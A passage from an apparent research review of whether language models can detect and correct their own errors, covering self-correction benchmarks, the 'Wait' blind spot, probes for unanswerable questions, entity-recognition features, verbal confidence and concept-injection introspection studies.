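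Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, had a model rewrite true sentences so that one detail became false, for example by turning a Scottish musician into an Irish one. The same model then had to say whether each sentence contained misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9% of the false sentences when it answered immediately and 58.2% when it first reasoned step by step. It also wrongly flagged more of the true sentences when it reasoned first, about 11% compared with about 4%.

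Step-by-step reasoning probably helped because the model wrote down what it knew about the musician before it judged the sentence. When it knew little, reasoning helped less. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more than 80% of the falsehoods about geography and companies, but fewer than 40% of those about people and entertainment. It also did better on subjects whose Wikipedia pages get more visitors.

The model wrote these falsehoods on request, so they were hallucinations only in a loose sense. To test whether they resembled real mistakes, Kadotani and colleagues hid the false detail and had the model fill the gap. The model produced the same false detail 3.17% of the time, about four times as often as expected by chance, which they take as a sign that the falsehoods were realistic. But the low rate also means that the model would seldom have made these particular mistakes unprompted, and it may be worse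 at recognising mistakes it makes spontaneously.

### Why early gains from self-review disappeared

By 2023, several groups had reported that models improved their answers by looking for problems in them and then answering again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced much of the improvement to a flaw in the experiments. The earlier groups had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop. If the first answer was right, the model never reviewed it and so could not replace it with a wrong one.

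When a model reviews only its wrong answers, even random changes look like self-correction. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 75.8% of a set of common-sense questions with five options each. If it had replaced each wrong answer with a random choice from the remaining options, up to twice, it would have scored about 88%. Reviewing its wrong answers raised its score to 89.7%, hardly better than random guessing. When Huang and colleagues let GPT-3.5 review every answer, its score fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

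Such a large fall probably has more to do with the prompt than with what GPT-3.5 knew. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to review its answer pushed it towards another option, and the wrong options in this test were often plausible. GPT-4 lost only 2.5 points on the same kind of question. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two rounds, and GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5 kept most of its answers to these problems, but when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

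Huang and colleagues found two further flaws in earlier work. First, some studies compared methods that use many answers with a single answer. One such method, in which several copies of a model debate a problem, solved 83.0% of the school problems with nine responses, while taking the most common of nine independent answers solved 88.2%. Second, other studies began with a poor prompt and gave the full instructions only at the review stage. On one writing task, putting those instructions in the first prompt gave a score of 81.8, and reviewing the output then lowered the score to 75.1.

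Later studies are more favourable, though some share these flaws. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several review methods across a range of models. One method, Self-Refine, raised the average score on a set of hard science questions from 18.6% to 40.7%. But these questions normally have four options, so guessing should give 25%. A starting score below that suggests the first prompt or the marking put the first answers at a disadvantage. On school mathematics, Self-Refine raised the score by 5.3 points, while another method, used without the search tools it was designed for, lowered it by 18.8.

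### Where a second look helps

Whether a review helps depends largely on how easily the model can check the answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five newer models SAT puzzles, which list conditions such as "A or B must be true" and "A or C must be false". The model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy every condition. Finding them can take a long search, but checking a proposed solution only means going through the list. The models then reviewed their solutions without tools or outside hints.

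Stav and colleagues also used expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which offer no such easy check. The last two figures in each cell are shares of all questions:

| Model | SAT: score before and after | SAT: wrong to right, right to wrong | Exam: score before and after | Exam: wrong to right, right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6%, 65.0% | 32.5%, 2.1% | 9.5%, 12.5% | 9.0%, 6.0% |
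| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6%, 93.6% | 17.9%, 0% | 11.0%, 13.5% | 11.0%, 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6%, 92.7% | 14.5%, 0.4% | 13.5%, 20.0% | 15.0%, 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7%, 82.9% | 22.6%, 0.4% | 16.5%, 23.5% | 15.5%, 8.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0%, 100% | 3.0%, 0% | 34.2%, 35.4% | 10.6%, 9.3% |

When Mistral Large reviewed its SAT solutions, it fixed half of the wrong ones and spoiled only 6% of the right ones. Stav and colleagues didn't compare reviewing with simply trying again, which would also fix some wrong solutions. But trying again would probably spoil more of the right ones, so the low rate of damage is good evidence that the models could tell which solutions failed.

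On the exam, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11% of the questions right at first, but kept those correct answers through the review on only 2.5% of all questions. Its overall score still rose slightly, but this is weak evidence that it noticed any mistakes, because it may mostly have been replacing guesses with other guesses.

Stav and colleagues found the same pattern within a third test, of many kinds of reasoning problem. They had two other models rate how checkable each kind was, and reviewing helped more on the kinds with higher ratings (a correlation of 0.65). It helped little or not at all on film recommendations, for example. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several words, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored worse after reviewing. It changed its clue on about 99% of turns, so it wasn't using the review to find mistakes.

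### The same error in two places

Even where a check is easy, a model may not make one unless somebody asks. Tsui's Self-Correction Bench measures this gap by planting the same error in the model's reply and in the user's message. If a model corrects the error for the user but leaves it in its own reply, it can't be for lack of knowledge. Tsui calls the gap the *self-correction blind spot* and defines it as

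$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message but 28% when it is in the model's own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 0.65, close to Tsui's average of 64.5%. A blind spot of 0 means the position of the error makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own reply.

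The benchmark has three parts. The first consists of 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. The second has 1,313 school mathematics problems, for which GPT-4.1 wrote solutions containing a deliberate mistake. The third has 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had really made. The table shows how often the 14 models reached the right answer:

| Test | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" |
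|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own replies, while Qwen3-14B, with reasoning turned off, recovered from 0.4%. The blind spot also appeared outside mathematics, averaging 62.8% on logic and object-tracking problems in a smaller group of models. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%. It corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message but 42.7% of those in its own reply.

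The word "Wait" closed 89.3% of the gap, although it contains no information about what the mistake is or whether there is one. The models must therefore already have been able to find and fix most of these errors. This is some of the clearest evidence that models can do more than they do by default.

As Tsui acknowledges, the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears. The model starts a new reply after an error in the user's message, but continues an existing reply after an error in its own text. If that reply already says "The answer is 3.", it looks finished, and training for concision favours ending it there. Adding "Wait" may work partly because the reply can no longer end at that point.

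### Competing explanations of the blind spot

Tsui blames training data, because datasets that teach models to follow instructions consist mostly of polished answers, and people who write or rate answers prefer ones without mistakes. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm". In five common instruction datasets, the typical example contained none. In two large datasets of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

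Tsui tested this explanation by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of such reasoning, which closed 76.0% of the gap. Over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematical problems. On the school problems, it recovered from 36.3% of the errors in its own replies, up from 1.9%. The 76.0% figure slightly overstates the benefit, because the model also became worse at correcting the user's errors on these problems (55.6%, down from 65.2%), which also narrows the gap.

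Tsui's steering experiments provide a second line of evidence. They used a *conversational-role direction*, Tsui's term for the direction that separates errors in the model's own reply from the same errors in the user's message. Shifting Llama's activations towards the state for a user's error raised its recovery rate on the school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a shift of the same size in a random direction had no effect. Too strong a shift made results worse on some tests. The role direction therefore affects correction, but even the strongest shift left Llama well short of the 65.2% it achieved when the error was in the user's message.

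Adding "Wait" barely moved activations along this direction, so the word seems to work through a different mechanism. Tsui suggests that models have learned from ordinary text that "Wait" tends to come before a change of mind.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, think the label on a message matters most. Chat software labels each piece of text with its source, such as the user, the model or a tool. The researchers planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning. They then copied it word for word into a new message labelled as coming from the user, a calculator or a stored memory, and asked the model to check its reasoning. In a comparison condition, the model got the request without the copy. They counted a success only if the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

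Relabelling significantly raised the success rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, by 23 to 93 percentage points. On arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B never named the error when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so 86.7% of the time when a copy also appeared as a stored memory. The extra copy doesn't seem to be the main reason, since repeating the claim within Qwen2.5 72B's own reasoning raised its success rate by only 6.7 points. Warning Qwen that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate. Each result comes from about 30 problems, which Chen and colleagues chose because the model had failed to correct the error unaided.

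They conclude that models have learned to respond to claims from other sources but have not practised singling out one of their own. On this account, models are still able to check claims. When told to audit its reasoning, a model often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim. Relabelling had no significant effect on how often the final answer was right. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) leaves open whether models also notice contradictions in their reasoning without reporting them.

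This distinction helps reconcile the two studies. Tsui scored final answers, usually without asking the model to check anything, and found a large gap. Chen and colleagues always asked for an audit and found that the gap was mainly in what the model reported. The request to audit may have some of the same effect as "Wait". Chen and colleagues consider the word itself incidental, because user messages worked about as well without it. But unlike Tsui, they never added it to the model's own reply, so their result doesn't rule out that the word has a separate effect there.

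A model can also admit mistakes fluently but have poor judgement. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to pick out an answer written by a teenager, then learned which one it was and explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations, often using words such as "stereotype". It also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six when it judged the answers independently. Admitting a mistake after learning the correct answer is therefore poor evidence that a model could have found the mistake itself.

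Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a mathematical theory in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They treat an error as a disturbance in the model's activations, and ρ measures how much it grows as the model keeps writing. They claim that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait" removes it if the word's strength exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). But their derivation gives the opposite condition, that the strength must be below this threshold. The stated rule also fails, because the threshold is zero or negative whenever ρ is at least 1. Any word with any effect should then remove the blind spot, but Tsui found that "But" and "However" worked clearly less well than "Wait" on the school problems.

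### Planted errors and natural ones

All these explanations concern errors that researchers planted. A model's own errors differ because it failed to avoid them when writing. Many come from a gap in its knowledge or a method it hasn't learned properly, and it may be unable to correct those whether they appear in its own text or someone else's.

When the error was in the user's message, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer on 65.2% of the school problems, where GPT-4.1 had written the mistakes, and on 18.1% of the harder problems, where the mistakes came from other language models. It caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of its own uncorrected errors when they were presented as if from outside. This decline is partly due to harder problems. When Tsui removed the competition mathematics from one dataset, Llama's rate rose from 9.9% to 12.4%, which is still far below its rate for planted errors.

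Tsui describes such rates as a lower bound on the errors that models had the knowledge to catch. But some catches may have been lucky second attempts, since the experiment didn't compare them with simply answering again. The figures come from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may catch more.

A model with a 64.5% blind spot on planted errors therefore won't fix 64.5% more of its real errors when someone adds "Wait". Stronger models might even gain less. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* suggests that strong models no longer make easy mistakes, so the ones that remain are harder to correct.

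Models have more trouble catching an error when they don't know the relevant fact. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), four models drafted an answer, wrote questions to check it, answered those separately and then revised the draft. For a physical quantity called formation energy, the error rate was 29.5% with the checks and 31.3% without them. The models couldn't verify a number they didn't know, and looking it up with a tool worked much better.

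### Models that check themselves while reasoning

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, often check themselves without being asked. Tsui found that their blind spots were small or negative. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 recovered from 91.6% of the errors planted in its own solutions to school problems, and from 88.9% of those planted in the user's message.

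The Qwen3 models can run the same weights with or without reasoning, depending on a setting in the chat format. Averaged over the three tests, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own replies without reasoning and 84.3% with it. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised recovery to 86.8%. Reasoning is close to a "mode" because users don't have to ask for a check once it is on, but the model doesn't keep the habit when it is off, even though its knowledge is the same.

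These checks are more useful partway through a problem than after the model has reached an answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) mapped how the steps in reasoning models' working relate to each other. On average, the models checked a recent step 19.1 times per problem and a finished answer 6.1 times. When they corrected a step partway through, the new version was more likely to be right than the old one, and more likely to lead to the right answer. Checks on a finished answer mostly restated it.

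*First Try Matters* (2025) found much the same after the first complete answer. Most further reflection confirmed that answer, and usually less than 2% of reflections corrected a wrong one. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what we would expect if doubt triggered the checking. Training may improve this. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models trained to judge their own solutions became better at catching errors while reasoning.

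Forcing a model to reconsider has mixed effects. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) added a cue to reconsider and had models try each problem again. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 answers changing from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. These figures imply that the models corrected about 23% of their wrong answers and got about 23% of their right ones wrong on the second try. Accuracy rose overall because they started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. On crossword clues, the changes nearly cancelled out, with 5,380 improvements and 5,004 losses.

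Longer reasoning can also repeat a mistake instead of exposing it. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) had models answer questions directly, then again with full reasoning. When the direct answer was wrong, the reasoning often reached the same wrong answer.

Models may be especially prone to this on factual questions, because they can't work out an obscure date in the way they can recalculate a sum. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that wrong answers to short factual questions first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning when the model used little reasoning, and 17.2% of the way through when it used a lot. That comparison is weak evidence by itself, because the same starting point is a smaller percentage of a longer text. But the wrong answers also came up more often as the reasoning grew longer, and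 models sometimes recalled or invented details to support them. In one example, gpt-oss-20b began by expressing uncertainty, grew steadily more confident as it reasoned, and gave a wrong answer.

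## Whether uncertainty and ignorance are represented inside the model

After a model has reasoned its way to a confident wrong answer, its text may no longer show doubt, but its activations still might. If so, developers could train the model to report the doubt or build a separate check that detects it in the activations. Otherwise, training can only teach the model which questions usually call for doubt.

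Researchers often write that a model "represents" or "encodes" uncertainty, but they use these words for findings of very different strength, from evidence that a probe can read the uncertainty to evidence that the model relies on it.

### From a readable pattern to a signal in use

Suppose a probe reads a model's activations and can tell whether a question is unanswerable 85% of the time. The activations must contain something that goes with being unanswerable. But they also reflect the question's topic, length and wording, and the probe may be using any of these. Stronger claims need further tests:

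| Claim | Test | What a positive result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the property | Try the probe on questions it wasn't trained on | The activations hold no relevant information |
| The probe beats controls | Compare it with a probe trained on shuffled labels, a classifier that sees only the question, and a probe on another model's activations | Memorised examples, cues in the wording, and difficulty that is the same for every model |
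| The signal transfers | Try the same probe on new subjects and kinds of question | A pattern peculiar to one dataset |
| The signal can change behaviour | Add, remove or exchange the pattern while keeping the text the same | Information that has no effect on the output |
| The model uses the signal in normal operation | Remove or block the signal at its ordinary strength and see whether the behaviour gets worse | An effect that appears only when researchers push activations to unusual values |

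Shuffling the labels checks the probe by assigning "answerable" and "unanswerable" at random. This leaves nothing to learn, so a high score means that the probe has memorised its examples or that the same questions appear in both the training and test sets. The other two controls test what the probe has learned. Seo and colleagues compared it with a classifier given only the question, and Ashuach and colleagues used other models' activations. Both comparisons showed that much of what probes pick up is available without looking inside the model being studied.

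A signal can fail one of these tests and still pass a later one. For example, a signal that tracks whether a name is familiar won't transfer to arithmetic, but a model may still rely on it whenever a question contains a name.

### Whether a passage contains the answer

In much of the research on unanswerable questions, the model has a passage to read. In one example from the dataset SQuAD 2.0, the passage explains that Norman architecture came before Early Gothic, and the question is what came after Early Gothic. The answer isn't in the passage, so the model should decline.

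*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters on three datasets that include unanswerable questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models usually answered these questions anyway. On a set of real Google searches, Flan-T5's F1 score for recognising unanswerable questions rose from 5.7 to 85.6 when the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable.

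Slobodkin and colleagues then trained probes on the activations at the first token of the reply. Even with the ordinary prompt, the probes had F1 scores between 75.5 and 90.4. These scores look less impressive given that a classifier that calls every question unanswerable would score about 67 on SQuAD, 57 on a dataset of questions that need several facts, and 82 on the Google searches. The probes scored only slightly higher than that on the Google searches, at 85.5 to 87.3.

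As a control, Slobodkin and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the numbers that represent a token before the model's layers process it, and these probes always scored below 50. This control is weak because those numbers contain no information about how the passage relates to the question. The original probes could still be detecting a shallow cue, such as how many words the passage and question share. That is plausible because the unanswerable questions in two of the datasets came from replacing the right passage with a similar but unhelpful one.

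Their test of whether the model used the information is stronger. They erased from one model's activations everything a linear probe could use to tell answerable from unanswerable questions. The model's own F1 score for recognising unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, while the share of answerable questions it got exactly right fell less, from 87.1% to 82.0%. The erasure therefore did some general damage, but it mostly harmed the model's ability to recognise unanswerable questions. Because the erasure removed a pattern that was already there, the result is evidence about how the model normally works.

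Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a signal that transfers better. They averaged a model's activations over unanswerable questions and subtracted the average over answerable ones:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{unanswerable}} - \bar{h}_{\text{answerable}}$$

They classified a new question by measuring how far its activations lay along $v$. Suppose activations consisted of two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for unanswerable questions and (1, 2) for answerable ones. The direction $v$ is then (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). Multiplying each average by $v$, number by number, and adding the products gives a score of 5 for unanswerable questions and 0 for answerable ones. A new question with activations (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 = 4, which is closer to 5 than to 0, so it would be classified as unanswerable.

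There is one such direction for every layer and for several token positions. Lavi and colleagues chose the direction that, when added to the activations, most increased the probability of a reply beginning with "un", the first token of "unanswerable".

With Llama 3 8B, this method detected 83.6% of the unanswerable questions in the dataset used to find the direction, while an ordinary probe detected 87%. On other datasets, the method's detection rate fell by an average of 7.4% across the two models tested, compared with 30.2% for the ordinary probe. The method's advantage was smaller on F1, which also penalises false alarms, and the ordinary probe transferred better to one of the four datasets.

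The direction also worked on questions without a passage, but only after Lavi and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a new cut-off between answerable and unanswerable. On SelfAware, which includes philosophical puzzles and matters of taste, the F1 score was 71 to 79 with a new cut-off and 46 to 57 without. On questions with false premises, the score was only 59 to 62 even with a new cut-off. A developer who used this detector to decide which questions a model should answer would have to choose a new cut-off for each kind of question, and the detector would still miss many false premises.

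It is also unclear what the direction represents. Lavi and colleagues chose it because it made the model write "unanswerable", so it may represent the decision to decline rather than the missing information that should lead to that decision. When they added it strongly, the models declined 95.2% of answerable questions and 96.8% of unanswerable ones. Without steering, however, they could use the direction to detect more unanswerable questions than the models declined when the prompt allowed them to, so some of the signal was present even when the model went on to answer.

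### One uncertainty direction or many

Anyone who reads the passage can see whether it contains the answer. Detecting whether a model will answer correctly from memory is harder, and there may be no single pattern for it.

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, studied models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on 16 datasets covering trivia, science, common sense, mathematics and programming. They trained a separate linear probe for each dataset and layer to predict whether the model's answer would be right. At the best layer, the probes were mostly between 55% and 80% accurate. They compared this with 50% for random guessing, but that is the right baseline only when the model gets half its answers wrong. If a small model gets 80% of a dataset wrong, a probe that always predicts a wrong answer would be 80% accurate.

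Each probe defines a direction in the activations, and these directions were almost at right angles. A probe that worked well on one dataset often performed close to chance on the others. In one model, however, probes trained on any of three sets of mathematical word problems worked well on the other two. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models have several distinct kinds of uncertainty.

The angles between probe directions are, alone, weak evidence that a model represents many kinds of uncertainty. If two numbers in a model's activations both rise whenever it is unsure, one probe might learn to use the first number and another the second. Their directions would then be at right angles even though both probes detect the same uncertainty.

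Poor transfer is better evidence, but it may also partly reflect the method. Cohen and colleagues tested each probe on new datasets using its original cut-off. Lavi and colleagues found that a direction could still separate two kinds of question on new data even when the old cut-off no longer fitted. A probe's accuracy could therefore fall to near 50% even if its direction still carried information. Measuring AUROC, which needs no cut-off, would help settle this. Lavi and colleagues also found that directions based on averages usually transferred better than trained probes.

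Post-training made the directions more general. Probes on models trained to follow instructions transferred better between datasets, as did probes on a model that Cohen had earlier helped train to use the IDK token. Probes on larger models transferred no better than those on smaller ones. Training may therefore be able to combine several local signals into a more general one, which a model could use more easily across subjects.

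Cohen and colleagues also asked the models whether they knew each answer. The accuracy of the models' replies correlated with the accuracy of the probes at 0.38 to 0.45. If each dataset is one data point, there are only 16, too few to be confident that the two are related at all. Even a clear correlation could mean only that mistakes are easier to predict on some datasets, whichever method one uses.

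### Familiar and unfamiliar names

The best-understood signal of ignorance concerns names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found it with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

$$h \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \cdots + b$$

Here $h$ is the model's activations, each $d$ is a direction from the dictionary, each $a$ is how strongly that direction is present, and $b$ is a constant. Most $a$ values are zero for any given token. The directions are often called *features* because many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

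Ferrando and colleagues asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They scored each feature by the difference in how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names, so a feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. They then picked the feature with the highest minimum score across the four categories, so that it had to work in all of them.

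The two resulting features responded to small changes in names. The known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-name feature was active more often, and the known-name feature less often, on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

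The unknown-name feature also affects behaviour. Adding it made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, even those about famous players. Adding the known-name feature led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. These additions were about twice as large as the model's ordinary activations, so alone they show only that the features *can* change its replies. But Ferrando and colleagues also altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write along the unknown-name direction, and the model then declined far fewer questions about unknown names. This suggests the model normally uses that direction when it declines. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

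The features were already present in the base model, before any training to decline questions, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal. This supports the view that models represent more about their limits than they express in their answers, at least for names.

The features also influence how the model retrieves facts. A model uses *attention* to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When a name was familiar, some parts of Gemma attended more to it and copied facts about it to where the answer would begin. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced this attention, even for familiar names.

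Yet the signal had little effect when Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B directly, using "Are you sure you know" followed by a name. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and adding either feature shifted the answer only slightly. Its recognition of names therefore affected whether it answered questions much more than it affected its reports of its own knowledge.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicts mistakes in the answers a chat model did give. The best one in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it is most active on passages about things nobody has disclosed, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The model may have reused a feature for information missing in the world to represent its own lack of information.

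### Declining by default

Gemma's unknown-name feature pushes the model towards declining. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They traced how groups of features influence each other as the model produces a reply. Here declining is the default, and something has to switch it off:

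1. A set of "can't answer" features favours a reply in which the model says it doesn't have the information.
2. If the question contains a familiar name, known-name features become active.
3. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude followed its default of declining to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a person the researchers had made up. When they added signals of familiarity to its activations, it began to invent an answer.

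The same thing can happen without any interference. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* uses the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Recognising his name suppresses the model's default refusal, even if the model doesn't know the fact the user wants, so it writes a plausible answer. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* notes that this could explain why models sometimes give false information about famous people while declining to answer questions about obscure ones.

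The signal in this mechanism is whether the model recognises the name, not whether it knows the fact being asked for. Recognising Karpathy's name is good evidence that a model knows what he does for a living, but poor evidence that it can list his papers. A better mechanism would check whether the model could retrieve the fact before suppressing the refusal.

Claude and Gemma may not work in quite the same way. If refusal were Gemma's default too, adding the known-name feature should have greatly reduced its refusals, but it reduced them only slightly. A model can also recognise a name but have false information about it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a later experiment in several languages, found that steering still worked when the model, in Arabic, placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

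### Where stated confidence comes from

A model asked how confident it is might work out an estimate on the spot or retrieve one it formed earlier. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigated this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, using trivia questions.

Their prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a line break, and then a request to rate its confidence. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on anything that comes later. If they contain an estimate of confidence, the model must have formed it before the request. Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations at the line break in four ways:

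| Method | What they did | Effect on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Added a direction for high or low confidence | It rose or fell |
| Patching | Scrambled the answer, then restored the original activations at the line break | It partly recovered |
| Noising | Replaced the activations with an average over many questions | It became partly unreliable |
| Swapping | Inserted activations from a question with high or low confidence | It moved towards the confidence of the other question |

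The swap is the most informative of these because it separates confidence from the content of the answer. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered confidence far more than activations from another high-confidence question did, so the drop was not just the disruption caused by inserting activations from any different question. The same changes made one token later had no effect.

Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between particular tokens to trace how information about confidence reaches the model's output. With a short prompt, preventing the final token from attending to the line break after the answer changed the stated confidence in about 21% of trials, compared with about 10% for a control. Preventing it from attending directly to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. Preventing the line break from attending to the answer had an effect in earlier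 layers. These results suggest that the model evaluates its answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it when asked for its confidence.

This is probably not the only route, because blocking it left most ratings unchanged. With a longer prompt, blocking the direct link had no effect, perhaps because the information could pass through the many tokens in between. The main findings also held for mathematics and exam questions, and for Qwen 2.5 7B. They mostly held for a reasoning model, although adding noise to the line break had less effect there because traces of confidence were spread throughout its reasoning.

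Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the stored estimate only summarises the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10.0% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38.0%. Changing the activations just before the answer, which determine its first token, had no effect on confidence. They conclude that the model makes a separate and richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question.

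Despite the extra information it carries, Gemma's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the average token probability alone, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Some of that information must therefore concern things that affect the stated confidence but not whether the answer is right, and the subject of the question could be one of them.

The experiments also show that a probe can read information the model doesn't seem to use. Probes could predict both correctness and stated confidence at several other tokens, including the one just after the line break, where changing the activations had no effect. Someone using only probes would have found "confidence" at all these tokens.

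The model forms the estimate from its finished answer, so the estimate comes too late to stop the model from giving that answer. It could still help the model withdraw or correct the answer.

### Reporting an injected concept

A model could use an internal signal without being able to report it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether a Claude model could report on its own activations, using a method called *concept injection*. Lindsey recorded the model's activations when the prompt asked about a word such as "dust", subtracted its average activations for other words, and used the difference as a direction for that concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, added the direction to them, and asked whether it noticed anything. Singh and colleagues later re-examined this method in other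 models.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection and then named the injected concept. The order mattered because a model that had already written the word could have noticed the concept by reading its own reply. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

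Lindsey tested two simple explanations for this result. The first was that injections make the model say "yes" to anything, but they did not produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose right answer was "no". The second was that the model claims to notice a thought because this gives it an excuse to talk about the concept. When the model was told to discuss a concept of its choice if it noticed nothing, the success rate was about the same, at 18%.

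In most trials, though, the model failed to notice the injected concept. After one injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Strong injections often produced nonsense. The explanation in the prompt also helped much, as only 2 replies out of 50 suggested that the model had noticed the concept when Lindsey simply asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Base models did no better than their false alarms would predict, so post-training seems to matter here too. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals raised many false alarms.

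In an experiment closer to error recognition, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. But when Lindsey added the direction for "bread" to the model's activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. The model apparently judged the word partly by its earlier activations, not just by how odd the word looked. This could help a model disown an error that someone else had planted, but not one it had produced in the ordinary way, since its earlier activations would be consistent with the error.

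Detecting an injected concept is also very different from recognising ignorance. An injection adds something strong and out of place, so a mechanism that responds to anything unusual might be enough to detect it. Ignorance is often an absence, because the model has failed to retrieve a fact, and a wrong answer based on a common misconception may involve nothing unusual. A model could therefore detect every injection and still be unable to tell that it had the wrong birthday for someone. Conversely, Gemma's unknown-name feature changes the model's behaviour even though Gemma is bad at saying which names it knows.

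### Reporting which answer is ahead

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) studied a more natural internal state, the competition between two possible answers. For example, if a prompt cites *Encyclopaedia Britannica* for the claim that the capital of France is New York, "Paris" and "New York" compete while the model reasons. Singh and colleagues re-examined this experiment.

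To measure the competition, they took activations from each step of the reasoning and inserted them into a separate prompt that asked the model to describe something. If the description mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present in those activations. An answer's *dominance* is the share of places where it was present. They call these representations beliefs only in the sense that the representations guide the reply, and a false answer may be represented as strongly as a true one.

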